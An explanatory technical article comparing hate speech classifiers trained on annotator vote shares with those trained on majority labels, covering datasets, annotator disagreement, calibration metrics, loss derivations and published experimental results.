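# Training hate speech classifiers on annotator vote shares: effects on calibration, recall and accuracy

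## Annotator votes, majority labels and calibrated predictions

A hate speech classifier is a program that reads an online comment and returns a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for comments that are more likely to be hateful. Developers train it on comments that people have labelled. Several people usually label each comment, because readers differ over what counts as hateful, and most developers then reduce the labels to one by majority vote. In soft-label training, the classifier instead learns to predict how the votes divided. Advocates of this method expect it to produce better calibrated scores. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the comments that score near 0.7 are hateful.

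### From three votes to one score

Suppose three annotators read the same comment. Two mark it as hateful and one does not, so the vote share for "hateful" is two thirds. The majority label, or hard label, is 1, which leaves the dissenting vote out of the training data. The soft label includes that vote by giving a probability distribution over the possible labels, here 0.67 on "hateful" and 0.33 on "not hateful". With only two labels, the first number determines the second, so the soft label can be written as 0.67. If all three annotators had marked the comment as hateful, the majority label would still be 1, but the soft label would be 1.00.

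Vote shares are calculated the same way for any number of votes or labels. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017) represents a vote of seven in ten for "personal attack" as [0.3, 0.7], where a majority label would be [0, 1]. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses three labels, and represents two votes for "hate speech" and one for "offensive" as 0.67 for "hate speech", 0.33 for "offensive" and 0 for "normal".

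The choice of training label changes what a classifier's score means. According to Wulczyn and colleagues, a classifier trained on vote shares predicts the fraction of annotators who would object to a comment, while one trained on majority labels predicts the probability that most of them would. If two thirds of all possible annotators would call a comment hateful, the fraction is 0.67, but the probability that most of a large panel would call it hateful is close to 1.

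A moderation system usually compares the score with a threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a documentation page for the commenting software Talk, gives a default threshold of 0.8 for scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API. If a comment scores higher, Talk warns the commenter and offers a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, Talk withholds it for a moderator, who sees the score and decides whether to publish it. At the default threshold, the example comment would go through without a warning if the classifier reproduced the soft label of 0.67, but would trigger one if the classifier reproduced the majority label.

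### Four datasets

Most of the evidence on soft labels for abusive language comes from a few public datasets. They cover personal attacks, toxicity and hate speech, which are related but different. Below, "positive" means a comment that has the property its annotators were looking for.

The *Wikipedia personal attacks* dataset, from Wulczyn and colleagues, contains 115,737 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with about ten votes each. By majority label, 0.9% of the comments in a random sample were attacks. The researchers added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, which raised the share of attacks in the whole dataset to 11.7%.

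*Civil Comments* is much larger. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1,804,875 comments, 8.00% of them toxic, meaning rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a conversation. Three to ten people rated most comments, according to VentureBeat, though a few comments had as many as thousands of raters. The published toxicity value is a vote share, which some researchers convert to a binary label with a threshold of 0.5, as in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020).

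*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) holds 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, each with three votes. By majority label, 5,935 posts are hateful (29%), 5,480 are offensive and 7,814 are normal. On the other 919, all three annotators chose different labels. Some later studies, including *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024), merge the hateful and offensive classes into one positive class, which makes up 59% of the posts that have a majority label.

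The *Measuring Hate Speech* dataset contains comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, collected 50,070 comments and planned four reviews for each. The public release is smaller, with 135,556 annotations of 39,565 comments, or 3.4 per comment, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) gives an average of 2.7, which equals the number of released annotations divided by the 50,070 comments in the full collection. A typical comment has fewer than 3.4 votes, because every annotator also rated six comments from a small reference set, and the comments in that set received many votes. The dataset has no single share of positives, since its main outcome is a continuous score (above 0.5 is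 roughly hate speech). Any share would also be a poor guide to how common hate speech is on real platforms, because the researchers deliberately oversampled comments that looked very hateful.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators often disagree in these datasets. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.45 for the Wikipedia comments and 0.46 for HateXplain. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports 0.42 for HateXplain and 0.75 for a Portuguese dataset that two experts labelled. Expertise may explain part of that difference, but the experts also had an easier task, since they chose between two labels instead of three.

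Some of the disagreement is error. Crowdworkers earn a fixed sum for a repetitive and unpleasant task, and some of them rush. Wulczyn and colleagues removed the annotators who scored below 70% on test questions, about 2% of them. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) screened far more strictly in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*, keeping 8,472 of 11,143 annotators. They excluded people for finishing too quickly, giving erratic ratings or appearing to be outside the United States, among other reasons.

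HateXplain also seems to contain many labelling mistakes. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier's predictions differed from the majority label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those 597 posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts that insulted people for their identity. That is 17% of all test posts, although the researchers didn't review posts where the prediction matched the label, and some of their objections may reflect their own view of what counts as hate speech.

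Other comments are hard to interpret even for careful annotators. A post may use a group's own slang, a coded phrase or a quotation without its context, and Sachdeva and colleagues note that some annotators will miss such signals. Annotators for Measuring Hate Speech could answer "unclear", and when Cai and Zafarani removed those answers, median disagreement fell to 7.7% of its earlier value.

Annotators can also understand a comment in the same way and still draw the line in different places. Kennedy and colleagues built this into a statistical model. For annotator *j*, comment *n* and survey question *i*, the log-odds of choosing rating *k* over the next lower rating are

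θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, τ the difficulty of that step on the rating scale, and α the annotator's "severity". A higher α means a higher threshold for calling something hateful. One extra unit of it divides the odds of the higher rating by about 2.7, whatever the comment. Kennedy and colleagues put the reliability of their severity estimates at 94%, which would be hard to explain if annotators differed only through carelessness.

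People's thresholds for calling a comment toxic also vary with their experience. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, by Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic.

Muhumuza and colleagues tried to tell whether disagreements in HateXplain, where annotators split on 48.7% of the training posts, came from different thresholds or from errors. In 42.6% of the split test posts, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was "hate speech" or "offensive". The annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions, so the researchers compared the highlights of pairs who disagreed. In 58.2% of these pairs, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both, and some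 pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This fits different thresholds better than misreading, but it is not conclusive, because someone who skims a post for slurs will highlight the slur too. With three votes, a share of 0.67 can reflect either a real difference of opinion or one person's slip, and the researchers concede that three votes are too few to tell which.

### Measuring a classifier on ten comments

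The table below gives invented votes on ten comments and the scores of two invented classifiers. Comment 2 has the two-to-one vote from the earlier example.

| Comment | Votes for "hateful" | Majority label | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
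| 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both classifiers flag comments 1, 2 and 3. **Accuracy**, the share of decisions that match the label, is 0.80 because both classifiers wrongly flag comment 3 and miss comment 4. **Precision** is the share of flagged comments that are hateful, and **recall** is the share of hateful comments that are flagged. Both are 2 of 3 here. Many papers combine precision and recall in their harmonic mean, the F1 score. **Macro-averaging** means computing a metric for each class separately and taking the plain average, so that a small class counts as much as a large one. Recall on the non-hateful comments is 6 of 7, so macro recall is (0.67 + 0.86) / 2, or 0.76.

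All of these figures depend on the threshold, but **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. Borkan and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen negative example gets a lower score than a randomly chosen positive one. Three hateful and seven non-hateful comments make 21 pairs, and only the pair of comments 3 and 4 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 20/21, or 0.95. It is the same for both classifiers because they rank the comments identically.

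The classifiers' probabilities, though, differ greatly in reliability. Classifier B assigns nearly every comment a probability close to 0 or 1, yet it misclassifies two comments in ten. **Calibration** is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and three common metrics measure it in different ways. The figures here use majority labels as the outcome. Using vote shares would give different figures, and researchers disagree about which comparison is right.

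**ECE**, or expected calibration error, is based on the classifier's confidence in its own decision, which is the score if it flags the comment and 1 minus the score if it does not. The calculation groups decisions by confidence, then averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. For classifier A, comments 2 to 6 have an average confidence of 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.60. The other five have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 1.00. Both gaps are 0.05, so the ECE is also 0.05. Classifier B's confidences are all above 0.95 and form a single group, with an average of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.80, so its ECE is 0.18. Khurana and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the grouping. If all ten of classifier A's decisions go into one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80 and the ECE is zero.

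The **Brier score**, which is calculated without groups, is the average squared difference between the classifier's score and the outcome. Lower is better, and classifier A gets 0.10 while classifier B gets 0.19. **Log loss** is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Confident mistakes increase it the most. On comment 4, which is hateful, classifier A gave the correct label a probability of 0.40, for a loss of 0.92, while classifier B gave it 0.03, for a loss of 3.51. The average over all ten comments is 0.32 for classifier A and 0.71 for classifier B. Log loss is closely related to the loss that most classifiers minimise in training.

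Good calibration does not guarantee a useful classifier either. A classifier that returned 0.30 for every comment in the table would have an ECE of zero, because three in ten comments are hateful, but its AUC would be 0.50, no better than guessing. Its Brier score of 0.21 would be worse than that of the overconfident classifier B. The Brier score and log loss depend both on calibration and on how well a classifier separates hateful comments from the others, which is one reason to report them alongside ECE.

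### Rare hate speech and misleading accuracy

On most platforms, far fewer than three in ten comments are hateful. When one class greatly outnumbers the other, which is called class imbalance, accuracy is nearly useless. Among 1,000 random Wikipedia comments, about nine are personal attacks, so a classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 99.1% and a recall of zero. At the detection and false alarm rates in the table, classifier A would find six of the nine attacks and wrongly flag about 142 other comments, for an accuracy of 86%. Its macro recall would be 0.76, compared with 0.50 for the classifier that flags nothing. High precision is also hard to sustain when positives are rare, and only about 4% of the comments that classifier A flags would be attacks.

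Even in the small table, accuracy can stay the same while a classifier misses more hateful comments. If a platform raises the threshold from 0.5 to Talk's default of 0.8, classifier A becomes more conservative and flags only comment 1. It misses two hateful comments instead of one but no longer flags comment 3 by mistake, so its accuracy stays at 0.80 while its recall falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Classifier B, which has the same ranking but much worse calibration, still flags all three of its comments and keeps its recall of 0.67.

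A classifier trained on two-to-one votes can be expected to give more scores in the middle of the range, as classifier A does. This may make its probabilities better calibrated, but it may also push hateful comments below a threshold chosen for a more confident classifier.

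## How training on vote shares works

Training adjusts a classifier in many small steps to reduce its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the training labels. Most classifiers use a loss called cross-entropy. The soft-label version uses the same formula, with vote shares as labels instead of ones and zeros.

### Soft cross-entropy

A neural classifier first computes one unbounded number for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If zₖ is the logit for label *k*, the probability of that label is

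pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Soft cross-entropy compares these probabilities with the vote shares qₖ:

L = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

With a majority label, only one term remains and L is the ordinary log loss. Majority and soft labels favour different scores. For a comment with a two-to-one vote for "hateful", a score of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 under the majority label, and a score of 0.67 has a loss of 0.41. Under the soft label, the losses are 1.03 and 0.64, so 0.67 is the better score.

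The gradient gives the direction of each adjustment. From the softmax formula, log pₖ equals zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Because the vote shares add up to 1, the loss becomes

L = −Σₖ qₖ zₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The first term has the derivative −qₖ with respect to zₖ, and the second has the derivative pₖ, which gives

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − qₖ

If the classifier gives the two-to-one comment a score of 0.90, the gradient for the "hateful" logit is +0.23, so training lowers the logit. At 0.50 the gradient is −0.17, so training raises the logit. At 0.67 the gradient is zero. Under the majority label, the gradient at 0.67 is −0.33, and it is negative at every score because a softmax probability never reaches 1. Training therefore keeps pushing the score towards 1, as it would for a unanimous comment.

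To check that p = q is the only minimum, the loss can be split into two parts, as Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, do:

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ = −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ + Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

The first part is the entropy of the votes, which doesn't depend on the prediction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1, so its negative, Σ qₖ log(pₖ / qₖ), is at most Σ pₖ − Σ qₖ, which is zero. It equals zero only when p = q. The lowest possible loss is therefore the entropy, which is 0.64 for a two-to-one vote and zero for a unanimous one. A higher training loss under soft labels thus doesn't mean the classifier is worse.

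Singh and colleagues trained small networks on majority labels and on vote shares, for language inference, politeness and image classification. The loss on held-out examples started to rise earlier in training with majority labels than with vote shares, a sign of overfitting. One would expect this if disputed examples keep pushing the scores towards 0 or 1.

A classifier rarely learns about one comment in isolation, though. Suppose that it cannot tell *n* comments apart, perhaps because they are short posts built around the same insult. It has to give them all the same probabilities, so their total loss is

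−Σᵢ Σₖ qᵢₖ log pₖ = −n Σₖ q̄ₖ log pₖ

where q̄ is their average vote share. This is soft cross-entropy again, with its minimum at p = q̄. If three of four such comments have a vote share of 2/3 and the fourth has 1/3, the best score is 0.58. No panel of three can produce a share of 0.58, but a classifier can still learn it from many small panels. With majority labels, the same four comments would lead to a score of 0.75.

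### What a classifier learns from majority labels

Suppose that each annotator marks a certain kind of comment as hateful with probability *r*, independently of the others. Over many such comments the average vote share is *r*, and so is the score that soft-label training leads to. With three annotators, the majority label is 1 if all three vote "hateful", which has probability r³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3r²(1 − r). Together these make

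3r² − 2r³

and a classifier trained on majority labels learns to predict this number instead. If *r* is 0.7, it is 0.784. The additional confidence comes from the aggregation alone, since no annotator has become any surer. Larger panels add more of it, as this table shows (a coin toss settles ties among ten votes):

| Probability that one annotator votes "hateful" | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 10 |
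|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.028 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.099 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

The scores are further from 0.5 than the vote shares in both directions, so a comment that 30% of annotators would find hateful gets a score below 0.3. A score of 0.784 is still the correct probability that the majority of a new panel of three would find the comment hateful. It is overconfident only as a prediction of individual votes.

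Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, give the general formula for *m* annotators and derive its effect on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. If votes follow a logistic model, training on all the individual labels recovers the correct logits. Training on majority labels instead inflates the logits by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of *m*. It also uses the annotators less efficiently, because only comments near an even split still carry much information after aggregation.

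This advantage can reverse when annotators' votes follow a different curve from the one the classifier assumes, a case that Cheng and colleagues also study. More individual labels then stop improving the classifier's ability to separate the two classes, while more votes behind a majority label continue to improve it slowly. Their theory favors both methods because it assumes that all annotators lean the same way on any given comment, which annotators with different thresholds for hate speech often would not do.

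The inflation also depends on what the classifier can distinguish. Suppose it cannot tell apart comments that everyone finds hateful and an equal number that 40% of people find hateful. The average vote share is 0.70, but a majority of three annotators would label only 68% of these comments hateful, so majority labels lead to a slightly lower score than soft labels do. Aggregation adds confidence when people disagree about the same comment, but not when the apparent disagreement comes from mixing clear cases with doubtful ones.

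### Training on one annotator's label at a time

A developer can also train on the votes without computing a vote share. One way is to pick one of a comment's annotators at random each time the comment comes up in training and use only that person's label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove in *Same Target, Different Basins* that this gives the same expected loss and gradient as training on the soft label.

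The proof is short. The random label *y* is *k* with probability qₖ, and the loss for label *k* is −log pₖ, so the expected loss is −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, the soft cross-entropy. The gradient for a single label is p − e_y, where e_y is a vector with 1 in the position of the chosen label and 0 elsewhere. The average of e_y is q, which makes the expected gradient p − q. Only e_y varies from draw to draw, and its covariance matrix is

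Diag(q) − qqᵀ

where Diag(q) has the vote shares on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This is the additional variance that sampling introduces.

In the two-to-one example, a classifier that predicts 0.67 and is trained on sampled labels gets a gradient of −0.33 two-thirds of the time and +0.67 the other third. The average is zero, the same as the gradient from the soft label, but the sampled gradients have a variance of 0.22. The variance is zero when annotators are unanimous, so sampling adds the most noise where they disagree the most. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's image experiments, the correlation between disagreement and gradient variance averaged 0.94.

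Annotation-level training uses every label as a separate example. The losses for one comment's *m* labels add up to *m* times its soft cross-entropy, so annotation-level training is a form of soft-label training even though each label is hard. The factor *m* matters only when comments have different numbers of votes. In Civil Comments, a comment with 1,000 raters would count as much as 200 comments with five raters each. Dividing each comment's losses by its number of votes removes this imbalance.

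The same idea works with classifiers that accept only hard labels. *Learning with Confidence* (De Vries and Thierens, 2024) describes a method, credited to Sheng and colleagues (2008), that makes one copy of each example per class and weights each copy by the probability of its class. The two-to-one comment becomes a "hateful" example with weight 0.67 and a "not hateful" example with weight 0.33. Another method in the paper's comparison keeps only the majority label and weights the example by the majority's share of the votes. The gradient is then 0.67 × (p − 1), which still pushes the score towards 1, only more slowly, so the two methods are not equivalent.

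Methods with the same expected loss can still give different results, since the order and number of adjustments also matter. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets, three of them for hate speech, offensive language and misogyny. Annotation-level training and soft labels each beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and metric. Of the ten combinations where soft labels did not beat majority labels, eight used ordinary accuracy or F1. Most of the other metrics compare predictions with the votes, which favors methods trained on votes.

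Annotation-level training and soft labels usually performed about equally well. Annotation-level training did better with a large language model on a hate speech dataset of about 1,000 tweets and on a language inference dataset with 100 votes per example. Soft labels did better on a small Arabic dataset of misogynistic posts. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that large models benefit from training on one label at a time, but did not test this. They ruled out longer training as the cause, because training on soft labels for as many steps did not improve results. Annotation-level training also takes much more computation when each example has many votes, and it made the language inference dataset 100 times larger.

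### Turning votes into soft labels

*Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) compares the plain vote share with three other ways to compute soft labels. One applies the softmax function to the vote counts, so a label with *c* votes gets a probability proportional to exp(c). The other two, Dawid–Skene and MACE, are statistical models that estimate a comment's "true" class while allowing for unreliable annotators.

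The table gives the resulting probability of "hateful" when there are two labels. The Dawid–Skene column assumes, for illustration, that every annotator is right 80% of the time and that half of all comments are hateful. In practice, the model estimates both rates from the data.

| Votes for and against "hateful" | Vote share | Softmax over votes | Dawid–Skene (80% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
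| 2–1 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 3–0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 6–4 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 7–3 | 0.70 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

A single vote gives a vote share of 1.00, the same as a unanimous panel of any size. Applying softmax to the vote counts avoids this because it never gives a label a probability of zero. Khurana and colleagues chose softmax because their comments had only one to five votes each. But with two labels, softmax depends only on the difference between the vote counts, so a single vote and a two-to-one vote both become 0.73, even though only the second includes disagreement. With ten votes, softmax turns a 7–3 split into 0.98, close to the 1.00 that a majority label would give.

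The softmax values make more sense as estimates of a comment's unknown true class. If exactly one class is correct, both classes are equally common and each annotator is right 73% of the time, the softmax value equals the probability that the comment is hateful. Each additional hateful vote multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Dawid–Skene replaces the fixed 73% with error rates estimated for each annotator and class. For each possible true class, it multiplies the share of comments in that class by the probability of each vote the comment received, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the dissenter in a two-to-one vote is right 95% of the time and the other two only 60%, the probability of "hateful" falls from 0.80 to 0.11. MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) instead assumes that an annotator either labels a comment faithfully or follows a habit, such as always choosing the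 same label. It gives less weight to the votes of annotators who seem to follow such habits.

Both models can correct for careless annotators, but they treat all disagreement as error. If 60% of people find a comment hateful, the vote share settles at 0.60 as votes accumulate, while the Dawid–Skene probability typically moves towards 1. An annotator with an unusually high threshold for hate speech also gets a low accuracy estimate, even if that person applies the threshold consistently. A classifier trained on labels from these models learns how likely a comment is to be "truly" hateful, rather than the fraction of people who would call it hateful.

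In Wright and Augenstein's toxicity experiment, classifiers trained on Dawid–Skene or MACE labels had higher F1 scores than those trained on vote shares or softmax labels. They trained the classifiers on Civil Comments relabelled by annotators from selected identity groups, and tested them against the original annotators' labels. The result therefore shows which labels transferred best to a different group of annotators, but gives little evidence of how well the classifiers predicted vote shares. No method was consistently best across their four tasks.

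Another variant applies softmax to vote shares instead of vote counts. In *Stop Asian Hate!* (2021), this turns a unanimous vote among three labels from [1, 0, 0] into about [0.6, 0.2, 0.2]. The flattened labels improved classification in that study, which used a small dataset. They are clearly biased estimates of vote shares, because even a unanimous label gets a target of only about 0.6.

### Other loss functions

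Researchers also use losses other than cross-entropy. Muhumuza and colleagues train on vote shares with KL divergence, which differs from soft cross-entropy only by the entropy of the votes. Since that entropy is fixed, the two losses have identical gradients. *Disagreeing Rationales* also tests squared error and inverse KL divergence, which swaps the prediction and the vote shares. Khurana and colleagues prefer Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the prediction and the vote shares each diverge from their average, *m*.

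For a single comment, all five losses are smallest when the prediction equals the soft label. When a classifier cannot tell several comments apart, it gives them all the same score, and the best score depends on the loss. The last column below gives the best score for ten such comments, three that every annotator labeled hateful and seven that none did, with an average vote share of 0.30.

| Loss | Formula | Best score for the ten comments |
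|---|---|---|
| Soft cross-entropy | −Σ q log p | 0.30 |
| KL divergence | Σ q log(q / p) | 0.30 |
| Squared error | Σ (p − q)² | 0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | ½ Σ q log(q / m) + ½ Σ p log(p / m) | 0.18 |
| Inverse KL divergence | Σ p log(p / q) | none, since the loss is infinite |

Inverse KL divergence divides by the vote shares, so it fails when a share is zero. Using softmax labels or adding a small constant to each share avoids this. Squared error leads to the right average but corrects confident mistakes slowly. With two labels and the loss (p − q)², where p is the model's score for "hateful" and q is the vote share, the gradient with respect to the "hateful" logit is 2(p − q)p(1 − p). If a unanimously hateful comment gets a score of 0.01, the gradient is −0.02, compared with −0.99 for cross-entropy.

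A less obvious drawback of Jensen–Shannon divergence is that its best score for a group of comments can be far from the average of their labels. The best score is the distribution with the smallest total divergence from those labels, which Wright and Augenstein call the Jensen–Shannon centroid. If one comment in ten is unanimously hateful, rather than three in ten, the average is 0.10 but the best score is about 0.002. This loss could therefore push scores much too low for rare hate speech that the classifier cannot easily distinguish from ordinary comments.

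Jensen–Shannon divergence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in Khurana and colleagues' comparison on HateXplain. With the language model RoBERTa-large, the ECE was 0.106 for majority labels, 0.055 for soft cross-entropy, 0.053 for squared error and 0.037 for Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also report that the soft losses tended to make the classifier underconfident. Jensen–Shannon divergence favours more extreme scores, which would partly offset this and may explain its lower error. In the broader comparison by Kurniawan and colleagues, it performed well but generally worse than soft cross-entropy and annotation-level training. Some studies also add a soft-label loss to a majority-label loss or give rare classes more weight. With either change, the score that minimises the loss is no longer the average vote share.

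### Label smoothing

Label smoothing also replaces ones and zeros with less extreme numbers, but it does not use the votes. It takes a small amount of probability, ε, from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all *K* labels:

qₖ = (1 − ε)yₖ + ε/K

where yₖ is 1 for the majority label and 0 for the others. With two labels and an ε of 0.1, every comment with a "hateful" majority gets a target of 0.95, whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. Smoothing can therefore make a classifier less confident in general, but it contains no information about which comments people disagree on.

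Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images with many human labels each. Label smoothing reduced the ECE from 0.070 to 0.060, while soft labels reduced it to 0.019. The correlation between the classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement about an image was 0.39 with soft labels, 0.29 with majority labels and 0.21 with label smoothing.

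## The case that soft labels give better calibrated uncertainty

Supporters of soft-label training argue that disagreement among annotators is information about the comment, and that a classifier trained without it becomes overconfident. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) make the strongest form of this argument in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, writing that for ambiguous examples "the annotation distribution itself is the ground truth". On this view, training on vote shares improves calibration because they are the correct target.

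In a dataset of 1,120 tweets about Brexit, three Muslim immigrants in the UK and three people from a control group labelled each tweet for hate speech. Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues (2023) report in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* that whenever the two groups disagreed completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group did not. Careless votes would have produced some cases of the reverse. A soft label records such a tie as 0.50, while a majority label has to be picked at random.

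The strength of the evidence on calibration depends on how an experiment scores probabilities and which baselines it includes. Scoring against vote shares rather than majority labels favours a classifier trained on vote shares. One possible baseline is a classifier trained on majority labels and corrected by temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number fitted on held-out data. If this correction improves calibration as much as training on vote shares does, as *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) suggests for cyberbullying, the gain may not come from the votes. Most of the studies below don't include this baseline.

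### From images to text

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) made an influential early version of the argument in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*. They trained image classifiers on about 50 human labels per image and reported better accuracy and robustness. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because later researchers have asked how much of the gain came from correcting wrong labels.

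Singh and colleagues tested the idea on one image dataset and two text datasets. They kept a pretrained model fixed and trained a small network on top of it, ten times with majority labels and ten times with vote shares. They measured the KL divergence between the predictions and the vote shares, and the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the votes. This correlation is high if the classifier is most uncertain about the examples that divided annotators most.

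| Dataset | Votes per example | KL divergence, majority labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Entropy correlation, majority labels | Entropy correlation, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10H subset) | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Language inference | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

KL divergence fell by 32% on the images, 13% on language inference and 16% on politeness. The paper reports an average reduction of 32%, but these three figures average 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on language inference and hardly changed on the other two datasets.

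The lower KL divergence is unsurprising, since only the soft-label classifiers were trained to minimise it. The correlations are more informative, because a classifier that is too confident about everything can still be least confident about the examples annotators disagreed on most. The correlations improved on all three datasets but remained modest. A correlation of 0.28 means the classifier's uncertainty accounts for about 8% of the variation in how much annotators disagreed. The study did not include a temperature-scaled baseline or measure calibration against majority labels.

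### Separating better labels from softer ones

Collecting new votes for an old dataset shows how much people agree, but it also corrects labels that were wrong, and the corrections alone could improve a classifier. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) separated the two effects by training small networks on the original labels, on majority labels from new votes and on soft labels from the same new votes.

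Their data consisted of about 3,000 handwritten digits and 2,500 ambiguous digits generated by a neural network. About six people looked at each image and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. The majority label from these answers differed from the original label on about 3% of the handwritten images and 33% of the generated ones.

Relabelling helped most on generated images that people agreed about. New majority labels raised accuracy on these images by 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the network, and soft labels added another 4 to 7. On generated images that people disagreed about, relabelling added 1 to 4 points and soft labels 4 to 6. On the handwritten digits, relabelling made little difference, while soft labels added 1 to 5 points.

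The effect on the predicted probabilities was larger. The next table gives the KL divergence from the new soft labels on disputed images for LeNet, the most accurate of the three networks.

| Training labels | Handwritten digits | Generated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2.21 | 1.61 |
| New majority labels | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Soft labels | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Moving from new majority labels to soft labels accounts for 64% of the total improvement on handwritten digits, but only 38% on generated ones. On images without disagreement, LeNet did about equally well with either kind of new label. The original labels of the generated digits were also probabilities, but a model computed them, and they gave the worst results on those digits. Soft labels therefore help only if their probabilities match what people see.

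In hate speech research, hard and soft labels usually come from the same votes, so only the last step applies. That step may be smaller or larger for comments than for digits, and Pavlovic and colleagues caution against extending their results to language tasks. They scored probabilities against human soft labels and did not include a temperature-scaled baseline.

### Crowd-Calibrator on hate speech

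The most direct evidence on hate speech comes from Khurana and colleagues, who compared losses on HateXplain. Relative to training on majority labels, soft cross-entropy cut the ECE of RoBERTa-large by about half, and Jensen–Shannon divergence cut it by about two thirds. The smaller RoBERTa-base followed the same pattern, with an ECE of 0.097 for majority labels, 0.046 for soft cross-entropy and 0.032 for Jensen–Shannon divergence. These are all averages over five training runs.

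The researchers scored these predictions against majority labels, so soft labels had no built-in advantage, which makes the result more persuasive. But they didn't include a temperature-scaled baseline, so it is unclear whether that simple correction would have closed the gap.

The soft-trained classifiers' underconfidence is expected when calibration is measured against majority labels. A classifier that reproduced the softmax label of every comment exactly would always agree with the majority, so its accuracy would be 1.00, but its confidence would be only 0.73 for a two-to-one vote and 0.95 for a unanimous vote of three.

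Khurana and colleagues also combined HateXplain with Measuring Hate Speech, for a total of 41,832 training comments and 5,230 test comments. They trained RoBERTa-large on majority labels and on soft labels with Jensen–Shannon divergence, using five random seeds for each. Training on soft labels slightly improved ECE and the Brier score, and brought predictions slightly closer to the soft labels. Macro F1 hardly changed, which fits Muhumuza and colleagues' finding that soft labels did not significantly reduce errors at the boundary between hateful and offensive posts.

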